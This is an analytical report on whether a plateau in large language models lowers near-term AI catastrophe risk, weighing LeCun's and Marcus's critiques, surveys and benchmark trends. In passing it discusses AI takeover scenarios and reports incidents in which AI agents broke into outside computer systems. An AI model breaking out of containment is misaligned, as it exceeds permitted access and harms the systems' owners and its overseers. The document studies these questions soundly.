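# Does a plateau in large language models sharply lower near-term AI catastrophe risk?

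## What the argument says and what it needs

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers, company heads and commentators have argued over whether work on LLMs could lead within years to human extinction or something close to it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recounts.

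A common response to warnings of AI catastrophe is that language models are a dead end because they will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. People who argue this conclude that catastrophe is not a near-term danger and that we should worry about the harms AI does today. This report calls that inference the dead-end argument. Some people who also expect language models to fall short of AGI reject the conclusion.

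### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, says there are billions or trillions of them and that researchers mostly cannot tell what any single one contributes. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. An optimisation routine then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next, and the process repeats over an enormous body of text. Training thus lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next piece. Developers then usually train the model further, on human ratings of its answers or on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

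A chatbot is a user interface, and only one way of using a large language model. In the 2023 Noahpinion post *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, the economics blogger Noah Smith argued that language models only talk. Three years later, in another post there, *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he wrote that he would still have been right if he had said "chatbots". He had not foreseen that the underlying model could also learn to write computer code and complete a programming job from start to finish.

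Scaling means building larger models and training them on more data with more computation. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025. El Louadi describes the returns as following smooth power laws across more than six orders of magnitude. If *E* is the model's error and *C* the computation spent on training, then roughly *E* = *aC*^(−*b*), with *a* and *b* constant, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by the same fraction. But this is chiefly the error in predicting text, so its smooth decline does not show whether a particular ability, such as learning a new job over several months, will ever appear.

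"Catastrophe" here covers human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and a lasting loss of human control over the future. Writers also call much of this range "existential risk". Smith, writing on Noahpinion, separates AI that kills people from AI that leaves them "comfortably impotent", and fears the first far more. Many of the scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. A system with general intelligence might reach that level by improving itself. "Catastrophe" does not cover the present harms El Louadi names, which are lost jobs, biased outputs and the concentration of computing power in a few firms.

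### The argument in five steps

Laid out in full, the dead-end argument runs as follows.

1. Language models will not become AGI.
2. A catastrophe on the scale at issue requires AGI.
3. Nobody will soon find a successor to language models and scale it up.
4. So the risk of a near-term catastrophe is low.
5. So attention should move to the harms AI already causes.

"Successor" means whatever method would reach AGI if language models cannot, whether someone invents it from scratch or builds it partly from language models. "Near-term" means the five to ten years after late 2026.

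The blogger Scott Alexander, who rejects the argument, gives a shorter version in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*: language models can never be AGI, AGI needs a new paradigm, therefore AGI is too far off to worry about. His complaint is with the "therefore". The longer form makes it easier to see why someone might complain there, and a little probability helps. If a catastrophe requires AGI, then the chance of a catastrophe within ten years cannot be higher than the chance of AGI within ten years. If language models cannot become AGI, then AGI can only come from a successor. Together the two premises give

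P(catastrophe by year *T*) ≤ P(a successor reaches AGI by year *T*).

They give nothing more than that. A person who accepts both can put 2% on the right-hand side, or 50%, without contradicting either of them. Only a claim about successors brings the ceiling down, and that claim is step 3. (The true risk could of course sit well below the ceiling, for instance because AGI turned out to be easy to control. That would be a separate argument, and it would work just as well if language models did become AGI.)

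Step 5 depends on a view about priorities as well as on probability, because a small chance of an enormous loss can still deserve attention.

Brookings supports step 2 on the ground that today's AI is narrow, so when it goes wrong the damage, however dire, stays within particular domains. Other writers argue that present systems, or very similar ones, may already be dangerous enough in human hands. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* points out that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage, and Noahpinion worries most about a terrorist using AI to design viruses, which would not require AGI. The discussion below grants step 2 for the sake of argument, because without it a plateau would offer no safety and the timing of a successor would hardly matter.

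### Two meanings of "plateau"

People often express step 1 by saying that language models will plateau, and they mean at least two things by it.

In the plainer sense of "plateau", each new model is barely better than the last at anything, however much its developer spends. Brookings described roughly this in July 2025, when it reported that scaling up training had "hit a wall" and cited the modest gains of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of that year. Models have kept improving since then, which counts against the claim that there was a plateau in this sense.

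In the other sense of "plateau", models keep getting better at many tasks but still lack some ability that AGI requires. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has done the most to distinguish the two senses. In 2023 he published a set of questions and answers about people who expect language models to plateau before they can transform the world, and he counted himself among them. In June 2026 he added a note saying that he stood by the substance but regretted the word "plateau", and he gave chess engines as an example. Stockfish 18, the 2026 version of a leading chess program, easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version. Chess engines have not plateaued, yet nobody expects one to take over the world. Byrnes thinks language models might likewise improve without end at some things and stay bad at others, and that those others are important enough to keep the models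 from ever becoming transformative.

He granted that "plateau" could still describe this, given the right choice of test. For example, a chess engine's score on an exam that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia will climb to 50% and stay there.

A run of rising benchmark scores is strong evidence against a general halt in improvement. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that models lack a particular ability, unless the benchmark tests for that ability, and sceptics disagree about which ability is missing. Together, these make the claim hard to refute, which critics may fairly count against it. The type of plateau also matters for the development of a successor. If all improvement stopped, investors would notice and might withdraw some of their money. But models that lacked only one ability could keep earning revenue and helping with research for years, including research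 into whatever replaces them.

Here, a plateau is any state in which further work on language models brings them no closer to AGI, even if they still improve at some tasks. This definition covers both senses. The argument assumes a plateau, but that assumption is contested. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, saying that "superintelligence is arriving". If Wang is right, step 1 is probably false and the argument fails. The question here is how much safety would follow if he is wrong.

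### How new is a new paradigm?

Sceptics who accept step 1 usually say that AGI awaits a "new paradigm". A paradigm, in this debate, is a family of methods that a research field builds on for years at a time. The trouble is that families come in all sizes. Astral Codex Ten lists the discoveries that led to current models:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers, in 1967
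- modern deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, around 2010
- the transformer, the network design that language models use, in 2017
- training on human ratings, and with it the chatbot, in 2022
- models that reason step by step before answering, in 2024

Alexander treats these as branches on an evolutionary tree and asks how far back AGI and today's chatbots would share an ancestor. On his reading, LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and the best-known sceptic of language models, would put the split at about 2017. The first AGI may well use deep learning, on this view, but it will not be a language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, would put the split earlier and combine deep learning with something else.

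Steps 1 and 3 are hard to defend under the same definition of "language model". If the term means only a network that predicts the next piece of text, with nothing added, step 1 is easy to believe, but step 3 is hard to defend because a successor might be one good modification away. If it means anything that descends from today's models, including whatever memory, planning or further training developers add, a successor really would be a long way off, but step 1 becomes a very bold claim. A sceptic can choose either definition, but using the narrow one to establish step 1 and the broad one to establish step 3 would make the argument invalid, and this is easy to do by accident.

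### The step that goes unsaid

Public versions of the argument tend to give the first and fourth steps and skip the third. A clear example is Smith's 2023 Noahpinion post, which argued that language models are not AGI and that no plausible mechanism leads from them to the end of humanity. Smith conceded that AGI "might indeed kill us all" if it ever came to exist, but he gave no date. The closest he came was to say that language models might not have brought AGI any nearer than it was five or ten years earlier, which addresses only one route to AGI.

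LeCun argued the same way at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, on 16 September 2026. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he answered fears for humanity's survival by saying that language models have very limited capabilities and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He then presented JEPA, which he considers a better path. It is an architecture that builds an internal representation of its surroundings instead of predicting words as a language model does. JEPA is LeCun's own proposal, and he heads a company, AMI Labs. Whether his answer should reassure a listener depends on how soon JEPA might work. Brookings quotes him as saying in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades", a range that includes both the near term and later.

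The computer scientist Cal Newport comes closer to supporting step 3. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote in September 2026 that "many, many key technical innovations" separate today's systems from superintelligence, if it is possible at all, and that scaling language models will not supply them. He also dismissed the idea that the models could find these innovations themselves, which would rule out one fast route. But he did not say how long the innovations would take, and step 3 depends on that. A dozen might take a century, or well under a decade if enough people are looking for them. He then turned to the nearer harm that does worry him, "cyber mayhem" from reckless experiments.

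Brookings gives the fullest version of the argument, with a counterpart to every step. It says that AGI "seems remote", so there is plenty of time and policymakers should give most of their effort to more urgent risks. It relies partly on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey is decent evidence for something like step 1 but no evidence for step 3, since a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a different approach to succeed within five years. Brookings also names several alternatives that researchers favour, including symbolic reasoning and learning from direct interaction with an environment, but does not estimate how long any of them would take.

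In an academic version of the argument, El Louadi says that in sixty years nobody has observed a machine that keeps improving itself, that this should make people sceptical of near-term catastrophe, and that governments should turn to observable harms. Yet his own table of risks places misaligned superintelligence "5-10+ years" away, which overlaps with the near term. He also lists five major architectural advances from 2023 to 2025 and points out that human researchers, not models, devised them all. This is some evidence against self-improving machines, as he intends, but five advances in three years, even modest ones, hardly suggest that the humans have run out of ideas.

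Some sceptics are calm for reasons other than LLMs being a dead end. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about a string of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and that he blamed badly designed containment. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, and his main objection is that nobody has explained convincingly how a hostile one would kill everyone. Whether or not they are sound, these arguments do not depend on step 3, so a quick successor to LLMs would not refute them.

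For those who do rely on it, step 3 contains two claims about time. The first is about the discovery rate, the chance per year that someone finds a workable successor, given that nobody has found one yet. The second is about the scale-up lag, the time from a successor's first demonstration to its use at a scale where it could be dangerous. The lag depends on carry-over, the extent to which companies could use the chips, money, people and software they have gathered for language models on the new method. The discovery rate and the lag together determine the length of the reprieve, the extra time before dangerous AI that a plateau would bring. A low enough discovery rate would make step 3 true by itself, and so would a long enough lag, even if someone found a successor tomorrow.

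## Why sceptics think language models cannot become AGI

The technical case for step 1 comes mainly from Marcus and LeCun, who have seldom agreed. In March 2022, Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joked that cars with AI-powered driving assistance weren't hitting walls either (Marcus 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*). Both now think language models will fall short of general intelligence, but for different reasons, and they want to build different things instead.

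### LeCun: words are the easy case

LeCun starts from the probabilities that a language model gives to the possible next pieces of text, or tokens. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the model produces 100,000 numbers that add up to one. These numbers represent the uncertainty about which token will come next, and a computer can easily handle a list of that length.

Nobody can write such a list for video. Even a small colour frame, 256 pixels square with 256 levels for each of three colours, has about 10^473,000 possible versions. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview by a Google executive, LeCun calls giving each possible frame a probability "mathematically intractable". Some developers try to get round this by cutting frames into squares and treating each square like a word. LeCun says this doesn't work very well, because so much of the next frame depends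 on details missing from the earlier ones. For example, when a camera pans across a room, the first half of the shot doesn't determine the pattern of the carpet in the second half.

He cares about video because he thinks intelligence needs a "world model", which predicts what an action will lead to. If *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t* and *a*ₜ is an action, a world model is a function *f* with

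*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

A system with a good *f* can plan by applying *f* repeatedly to a proposed sequence of actions, checking how close the predicted end state is to the goal, and searching for a sequence that gets closer. Someone moving a sofa through a narrow doorway does roughly this when they picture tilting it before they lift, even if they have never seen that sofa or doorway before.

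A pure language model does no such search. It writes a token, adds it to the text and writes the next one. LeCun accepts that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he considers this a very primitive kind of search and says these systems are "no longer pure LLMs". This concession limits his claim about planning to pure language models, which developers have already started to move beyond.

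He also complains about the cost of the training that follows text prediction. Experts write or rate answers to common questions, but the uncommon ones are endless, and a model that seemed brilliant can fail at something basic because its training missed that version of the question.

A weak point in LeCun's case is that a network's training task does not determine what it learns internally. Predicting the next word of a physics solution or a detective story is easier for a system that represents the forces or the suspects, so training on text could produce a partial world model without anyone designing one. LeCun's argument about video shows that predicting every pixel is a bad way to learn about the world, but leaves open how much a network can learn from text.

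### How much data a child sees

LeCun often supports his case with a comparison between a language model and a small child. The text used to train the largest models comes to about 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and on LeCun's estimate the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × (2 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

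through the eyes alone. That is about as much as the model, from four years of looking around. Yet the text would take a person an absurdly long time to read. The data scientist Tho Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, notes a figure of 170,000 years for 10^13 tokens, at eight hours a day. LeCun concludes that text carries too little information, and that there is too little of it, to teach a machine how the world works.

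The result depends heavily on the inputs. Le records another version of LeCun's calculation, in which the child has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. Both versions assume two million nerve fibres, but the one Le records assumes that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second instead of 1, and that the text amounts to about 10^13 bytes instead of 10^14. Other estimates of the traffic through the optic nerves are lower, at 1 to 10 megabits a second. At those rates, the child would receive between 7 × 10^12 and 7 × 10^13 bytes, which is less than the 10^14 bytes of text.

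The number of raw bytes is a poor measure of useful information, because one moment of vision looks much like the next. LeCun sees this repetition as an advantage, since a system that learns by predicting missing parts of its data needs those parts to be related. But a child born blind receives almost none of this visual data and still develops general intelligence. Touch, hearing and the chance to act on things may make up for it, in which case the quantity of visual data is not crucial.

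If the child and the model really do get equal amounts of data, the child's better grasp of the physical world must come from the kind of data or the method of learning. LeCun's conclusion is slightly different, because he thinks both are causes.

### How JEPA works

His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), still learns by prediction, but it predicts a summary of what comes next without the detail. LeCun and Manyika discuss the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, as an example of this kind of prediction. The law predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity, without needing the position and speed of every molecule, which nobody could measure.

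For video, training goes roughly like this:

1. Take a clip and split it into a part the system may see, *x*, and a part it must predict, *y*. For example, *x* might be the first second and *y* the next.
2. Pass each part through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers called a representation. Call the two lists *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ.
3. Give *s*ₓ to a second network, the predictor, which outputs a guess *ŝ*ᵧ at the representation of the missing part.
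4. Measure the error as the distance between the guess and the real representation, for example ‖*ŝ*ᵧ − *s*ᵧ‖². No step compares pixels.
5. Adjust both networks to reduce the error, and repeat with many more clips.

In the panning shot, the encoder can leave out the carpet's pattern and still represent the floor. A language model is scored on the exact token that came next, so it can't leave out detail in the same way.

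The danger is that the encoder leaves out everything and outputs the same list of numbers for every clip. The predictor can then output that list too, and the error falls to zero although the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this "collapse" and says preventing it is the main difficulty. One remedy adds a penalty when the encoder's outputs vary too little from clip to clip. Another also trains the system on mismatched pairs, to which it must give a high error.

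To turn JEPA into a world model, engineers also feed the predictor an action, and it predicts the representation of the state that would follow. A planner can then search over sequences of actions as described above, using only these representations. To plan further ahead, LeCun wants several such models stacked in layers, with each higher layer dropping more detail and predicting over a longer period. He describes this hierarchy as something "we would need", and says that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" still separate the field from the kind of intelligence he is after. He reports no results in the interview that would allow a comparison between JEPA and a language model. The design answers his objections, but it doesn't prove that language models will fail, since both methods could work.

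### Marcus: copying without the rule

Marcus worries less about video than about how neural networks handle problems that differ from their training examples. He has raised this concern since 1998, when he ran a small experiment that he describes in *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann. He trained simple networks, with one layer between input and output, to repeat whatever number they received, which is the function *f*(*x*) = *x*. He wrote the numbers in binary and used only even ones for training.

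The networks then repeated new even numbers correctly in some cases, but they failed systematically on odd numbers. In binary, even numbers end in 0 (6 is 110) and odd numbers end in 1 (7 is 111). The training routine adjusts each connection in proportion to the signal passing through it. Since the last digit was always 0 in training, no signal passed through the connections from the last input, so they never changed, and the last output learned to stay at 0. Such a network will tend to turn 111 into 110, although a child who had noticed that the task was copying would get it right.

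Marcus concludes that networks interpolate well, filling in between examples they have seen, but extrapolate badly beyond them. Researchers call this problem distribution shift, because the new cases come from a different distribution than the training data. Marcus also borrows two terms from philosophy. The extension of "even number" is the list of all even numbers, and the intension is the abstract meaning that determines what belongs on the list. He thinks networks learn from the list and never get the meaning. He cites a paper by six Apple researchers as evidence that much larger, modern networks have the same flaw. He also points to river-crossing puzzles, where models have offered solutions that look right but include absurd extra steps.

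Marcus wants to add symbols. A classical computer program can contain the rule "for any *x*, output *x*", and because *x* can stand for anything, the rule works for odd numbers even if the program has never processed one. Marcus proposes combining such rules with neural networks. He compares neural networks to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, automatic System One, and the rules to his slower, deliberate System Two. His favourite precedent is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he counts as a hybrid of this kind. But he says a hybrid would get us only "part of the way".

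The 1998 result is sound, but it doesn't automatically apply to today's models. Those networks had one layer and a separate input for each digit, and they were trained only on even numbers. A language model has a very different design and trains on a large share of what people have put online, so many fewer questions fall outside what it was trained on. Developers can also keep adding whatever data is missing. Marcus replies that the world will keep producing cases nobody added, which is close to LeCun's complaint about uncommon questions. Only testing can settle how often those cases come up and how badly the models do on them.

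LeCun and Marcus also disagree about the remedy. LeCun wants machines to search over learned representations made of continuous numbers rather than reason in language, while Marcus wants explicit symbols. They can both be right that something is missing, but accepting this doesn't settle which of their rather different research programmes to pursue.

### The longer list of missing abilities

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists other gaps in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory (a structured record of particular past events), causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. The list comes from a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society.

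Continual learning means continuing to learn while in use. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. It can use what a person tells it during a conversation, because the conversation is part of its input, but this doesn't change its parameters. If developers retrain it on new material alone, it may lose some of what it knew. A new employee who stopped improving after the first morning would soon lose the job, however much they knew on arrival. People other than sceptics also take this limitation seriously. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* reports that Hassabis named continual learning and world models as things AGI still requires.

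Causal reasoning is the ability to work out what would happen if someone changed something. Statisticians write P(*Y* | *X*) for the probability of *Y* among cases where *X* is true, and P(*Y* | do(*X*)) for the probability of *Y* if someone makes *X* true. Rain is likely on a day when many people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make it rain. In its chapter on robots and other embodied systems, AAAI's *Future of AI Research* (2025) argues that systems which only observe, through text or video, typically learn correlations, whereas systems that act can test causes by trying things. This is an argument against language models becoming AGI, and also against the idea that a JEPA could learn everything it needs from watching. The same chapter says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning causes. Text also contains many accounts of experiments.

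The blogger Yarrow Bouchard (2025) goes further than most sceptics in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, claiming that language models have made no progress on any of six problems, including hierarchical planning, learning from small amounts of data, and reliability. This claim is hard to reconcile with the measurements below, at least for reliability and planning.

### What the AAAI survey asked

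The most quoted evidence for step 1 is a survey that accompanied the AAAI report of March 2025, which Brookings relies on. In that survey, 76% agreed that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as quoted by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) in *What are AI researchers worried about?* According to AAAI, about 20% of the 475 respondents were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research.

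That wording limits what the survey can support. "Current AI approaches" include more than language models, so a respondent who answered "very unlikely" was doubting more than chatbots. "Scaling up" is only one way to improve those approaches, so the same respondent could still think that current approaches plus one good idea would be enough. The wording also doesn't give a date or name a successor to current approaches, so the survey cannot support step 3.

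The 76% figure for AGI may also describe far fewer than 475 people, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose embodied AI. The same caution applies to a result that favours Marcus, in which 61.8% said at least half of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. If only those who chose the reasoning topic answered, about 160 people said so.

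Other surveys have asked for dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. The review warns that experts have no track record on this question and that rewording it changes the results substantially. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters at all. Still, these dates are compatible with doubts about scaling if researchers expect another approach to work. Marcus told Hoffmann that a better idea "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more".

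### Where the premise stands in late 2026

Most of these arguments predate the latest models. In February 2025 Marcus wrote that "pure scaling has not worked" and pointed out that xAI's Grok 3 used 15 times as much computation as Grok 2 and still made elementary mistakes. He expected some gains from giving models more time to reason before they answer, but mostly in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so produce huge amounts of reliable training data.

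Progress since then has not slowed on the broadest available measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167 (Epoch, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is about 16 points a year, so the faster pace has held.

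METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

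Both measures have limits. METR says that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so its measure would not show a slowdown among models beyond that point. A correction in March 2026 also cut the values for some recent models by up to 20%. Epoch's index has no natural unit, its values shift slightly between editions, and it can only measure abilities for which benchmarks exist.

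Within those limits, neither measure shows a general halt. The results also weaken some claims about particular abilities, such as the claim that language models cannot plan, which is now too simple. To finish a programming job that would take a person 16 hours, a system must carry out a long series of dependent steps and recover from some of its errors, whether or not it does so by the kind of search LeCun has in mind.

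But METR's tasks are mostly in software, which is where Marcus expected gains. A time horizon also says little about continual learning. A 16-hour task is one that takes a person 16 hours, and a model can complete it with knowledge it already had and keep nothing from the experience. Nor does a long horizon mean high reliability. Suppose that a model's failures strike at a constant rate as a task goes on. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then 0.5^(*t*/*H*), where *H* is its 50% horizon. With *H* at 16 hours, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. (METR does not claim that failures follow this rule, but it gives a sense of the gap.)

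Better evidence would come from tests that target the ability in dispute. Marcus proposed one in 2014, in which an AI system watches a new film and explains why the characters acted as they did and why a line is funny. A fair test of continual learning would put a model in an unfamiliar job for several months, allow its parameters and any notes it keeps to change, and check whether it improves as a person would. If a model passed, that would remove one of the best remaining reasons for believing step 1. If models kept failing while their scores on Epoch's index climbed, that would closely resemble the plateau Byrnes describes.

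## How sceptics get from a dead end to low near-term risk

The best-known sceptics differ widely in how they treat step 3, the claim that no successor will arrive soon. Brookings and El Louadi both conclude that near-term risk is low and attention should move elsewhere. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, accepts only part of that conclusion. He popularised the term "AGI" with a 2005 book and thinks people can build one. LeCun is the least worried, mostly for reasons that have little to do with language models.

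| Step | Brookings | El Louadi | Goertzel | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Language models will not become AGI | Argued | Argued in part | Argued | Argued |
| 2. Catastrophe requires AGI | Argued | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| 3. No successor soon | One brief argument | Assumed | Not claimed | Stated, hardly argued |
| 4. Near-term risk is low | Inferred from step 3 | Inferred from the record so far | Claimed only for existing models | Argued mostly on other grounds |
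| 5. Attention should move to present harms | Argued | Argued | Argued for existing models | Not argued |

### Judging the distance from today's systems

Brookings accepts much of what its opponents believe. It says that developing AGI would be extremely risky without progress on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. It also says that a general system told to improve itself could soon far surpass people. That would leave little time to react once AGI existed, so nearly all of the "plenty of time" Brookings says there is must come before AGI. To support its claim that there is time, it says that in July 2025 there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician.

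If true, this rules out existing models inventing their own successor, but not human researchers doing so. For example, David Silver of Google DeepMind and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, favour learning from direct interaction with an environment, one of the alternatives mentioned earlier. Brookings says collecting data for this "is just beginning", which could mean that success is far off or only that the work has started.

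Brookings also reports a more radical objection from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who thinks that general intelligence presupposes sentience, the capacity to feel. Her view would strongly support step 3, because it would also rule out most proposed successors, including JEPA. But it would undermine step 2, because a system that planned brilliantly and felt nothing could still do everything the warnings describe, even though it would not be generally intelligent in Vallor's sense.

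Progress could look slow until it is nearly complete. Brookings gives the example of pouring an ounce of water into an empty Lake Michigan and doubling the amount every 18 months. After 60 years the lake is still almost dry, after 80 it is 40 feet deep, and after 85 it is full. Brookings replies that exponential growth can't go on forever and that nothing guarantees it in AI. This is a fair reply to someone who predicts that advanced AI will arrive suddenly, but it doesn't help anyone predict that it will arrive late. Someone who saw the nearly dry lake in year 60 and expected it to take centuries to fill would also have been wrong.

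El Louadi counts his sixty years without a self-improving machine from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better ones. El Louadi says this record demands "a Bayesian update" towards scepticism. How big should the update be? Let *H* be the claim that self-improving AI will arrive within ten years, and *E* the fact that nobody has seen it yet. Bayes' rule gives

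P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*)P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*)P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*)P(not *H*)].

Suppose P(*H*) starts at 20% and P(*E* | not *H*) is 1. If *H* should have produced visible signs by now, P(*E* | *H*) might be 30%, and our estimate of P(*H*) falls to 7%. But suppose machines can only start improving themselves once they do AI research about as well as people. Then we would see nothing beforehand even if *H* were true, so P(*E* | *H*) is close to 1 and the estimate stays near 20%. Good's hypothesis is of this kind, since it concerns a machine that has already surpassed us.

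El Louadi's argument from costs is better. If models were automating their own improvement, each gain should get cheaper. He reports instead that annual research spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The MMLU gains had to shrink as models approached the maximum score of 100. The spending figures still suggest that companies were buying progress in those years rather than getting it from self-improvement. But they are little help in estimating what another method would cost, and El Louadi doesn't discuss one. He concedes that the record "doesn't rule out future acceleration".

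In August 2025, many people used a single product, OpenAI's newly released GPT-5, to judge how far away AGI was. Many had hoped the model would be as large an advance as GPT-4. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming", and more than 4,000 users signed a petition to get an older model back. Newport's explanation, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, was that companies were gaining less from training on text prediction (pre-training), so they had turned to the training that follows it (post-training). He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He concluded that it was safe, "at least for now", to ignore technology executives' more hyperbolic claims.

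Those claims were about mass unemployment and superintelligence, and Newport did not mention extinction. A commenter made the connection, writing that it would be "the ideal scenario" if AI levelled out for a while and was useful without major existential risks. Another commenter noticed that step 3 was missing, objecting that "AI" is much broader than "LLMs", so a halt in language models would not mean a halt in AI.

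GPT-5's reception was weak evidence even for a halt in language model progress, because people were comparing the model with their high hopes for it. Thirteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher on Epoch's index.

### Calm that would outlast the plateau

Goertzel makes a more limited claim than Brookings or El Louadi. He argues that incremental improvements to language models won't produce "human-capable AGI", his term for a system at least as able as people in every major dimension of intelligence. He calls it "dubious" to raise the risks of such a system when discussing present models, which are very far from that level. A future system that combined language models with other techniques would probably differ in character, and people would have to manage its ethical weaknesses differently.

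This is a claim about which machine to worry about, not when it will arrive. Goertzel is trying to build one himself. His OpenCog Hyperon project combines logical reasoning, evolving programs and other methods around a shared store of knowledge, and a language model can be one of the parts. When he says language models won't get there, he explicitly excludes systems like this, in which the language model isn't the main source of intelligence. So he avoids the equivocation described earlier, of using a narrow definition for step 1 and a broad one for step 3. This exclusion also means the successor he envisions could contain much of today's technology.

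He also thinks an AGI that matched people at every task would be "vastly superhuman" in many ways, because computers already far exceed people at some tasks. His optimism about such a machine rests on a separate argument, that AGIs with reflective designs and benevolent goals, educated in compassionate ways, would probably benefit humanity.

LeCun holds step 1, and Brown University (2026) quotes him describing the industry's bet on human-level language models as "complete BS". But in his interview with Forlini, published on 1 October 2026, he too gives a separate reason for calm. He calls the break-ins by AI agents mentioned earlier "totally preventable", because the agents did what people had asked of them and the containment was badly designed. His "zero concerns" in the article refers to these break-ins, although the headline applies it to human extinction. He also says he isn't worried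 "at all" about extinction.

He went further in Seoul on 12 October. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. A successor might be smart enough, so this reason holds only while the plateau lasts. But he also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. According to 金融界's Chinese report of the event, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he also said that better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risks of autonomous AI.

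A little notation shows how much his calm depends on engineering. If we grant steps 1 and 2, then over any period

P(catastrophe) = P(successor) × P(catastrophe | successor).

A plateau lowers the probability that a successor arrives, and good engineering lowers the probability that a successor, if it arrives, causes a catastrophe. LeCun doesn't give a number for either, but suppose he puts the second at 1 in 10,000. If a successor has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 20,000. If the chance is 5%, the risk is 1 in 200,000. He would have little reason to worry in either case. But someone who trusts LeCun about language models and doubts him about engineering doesn't have the same grounds for confidence.

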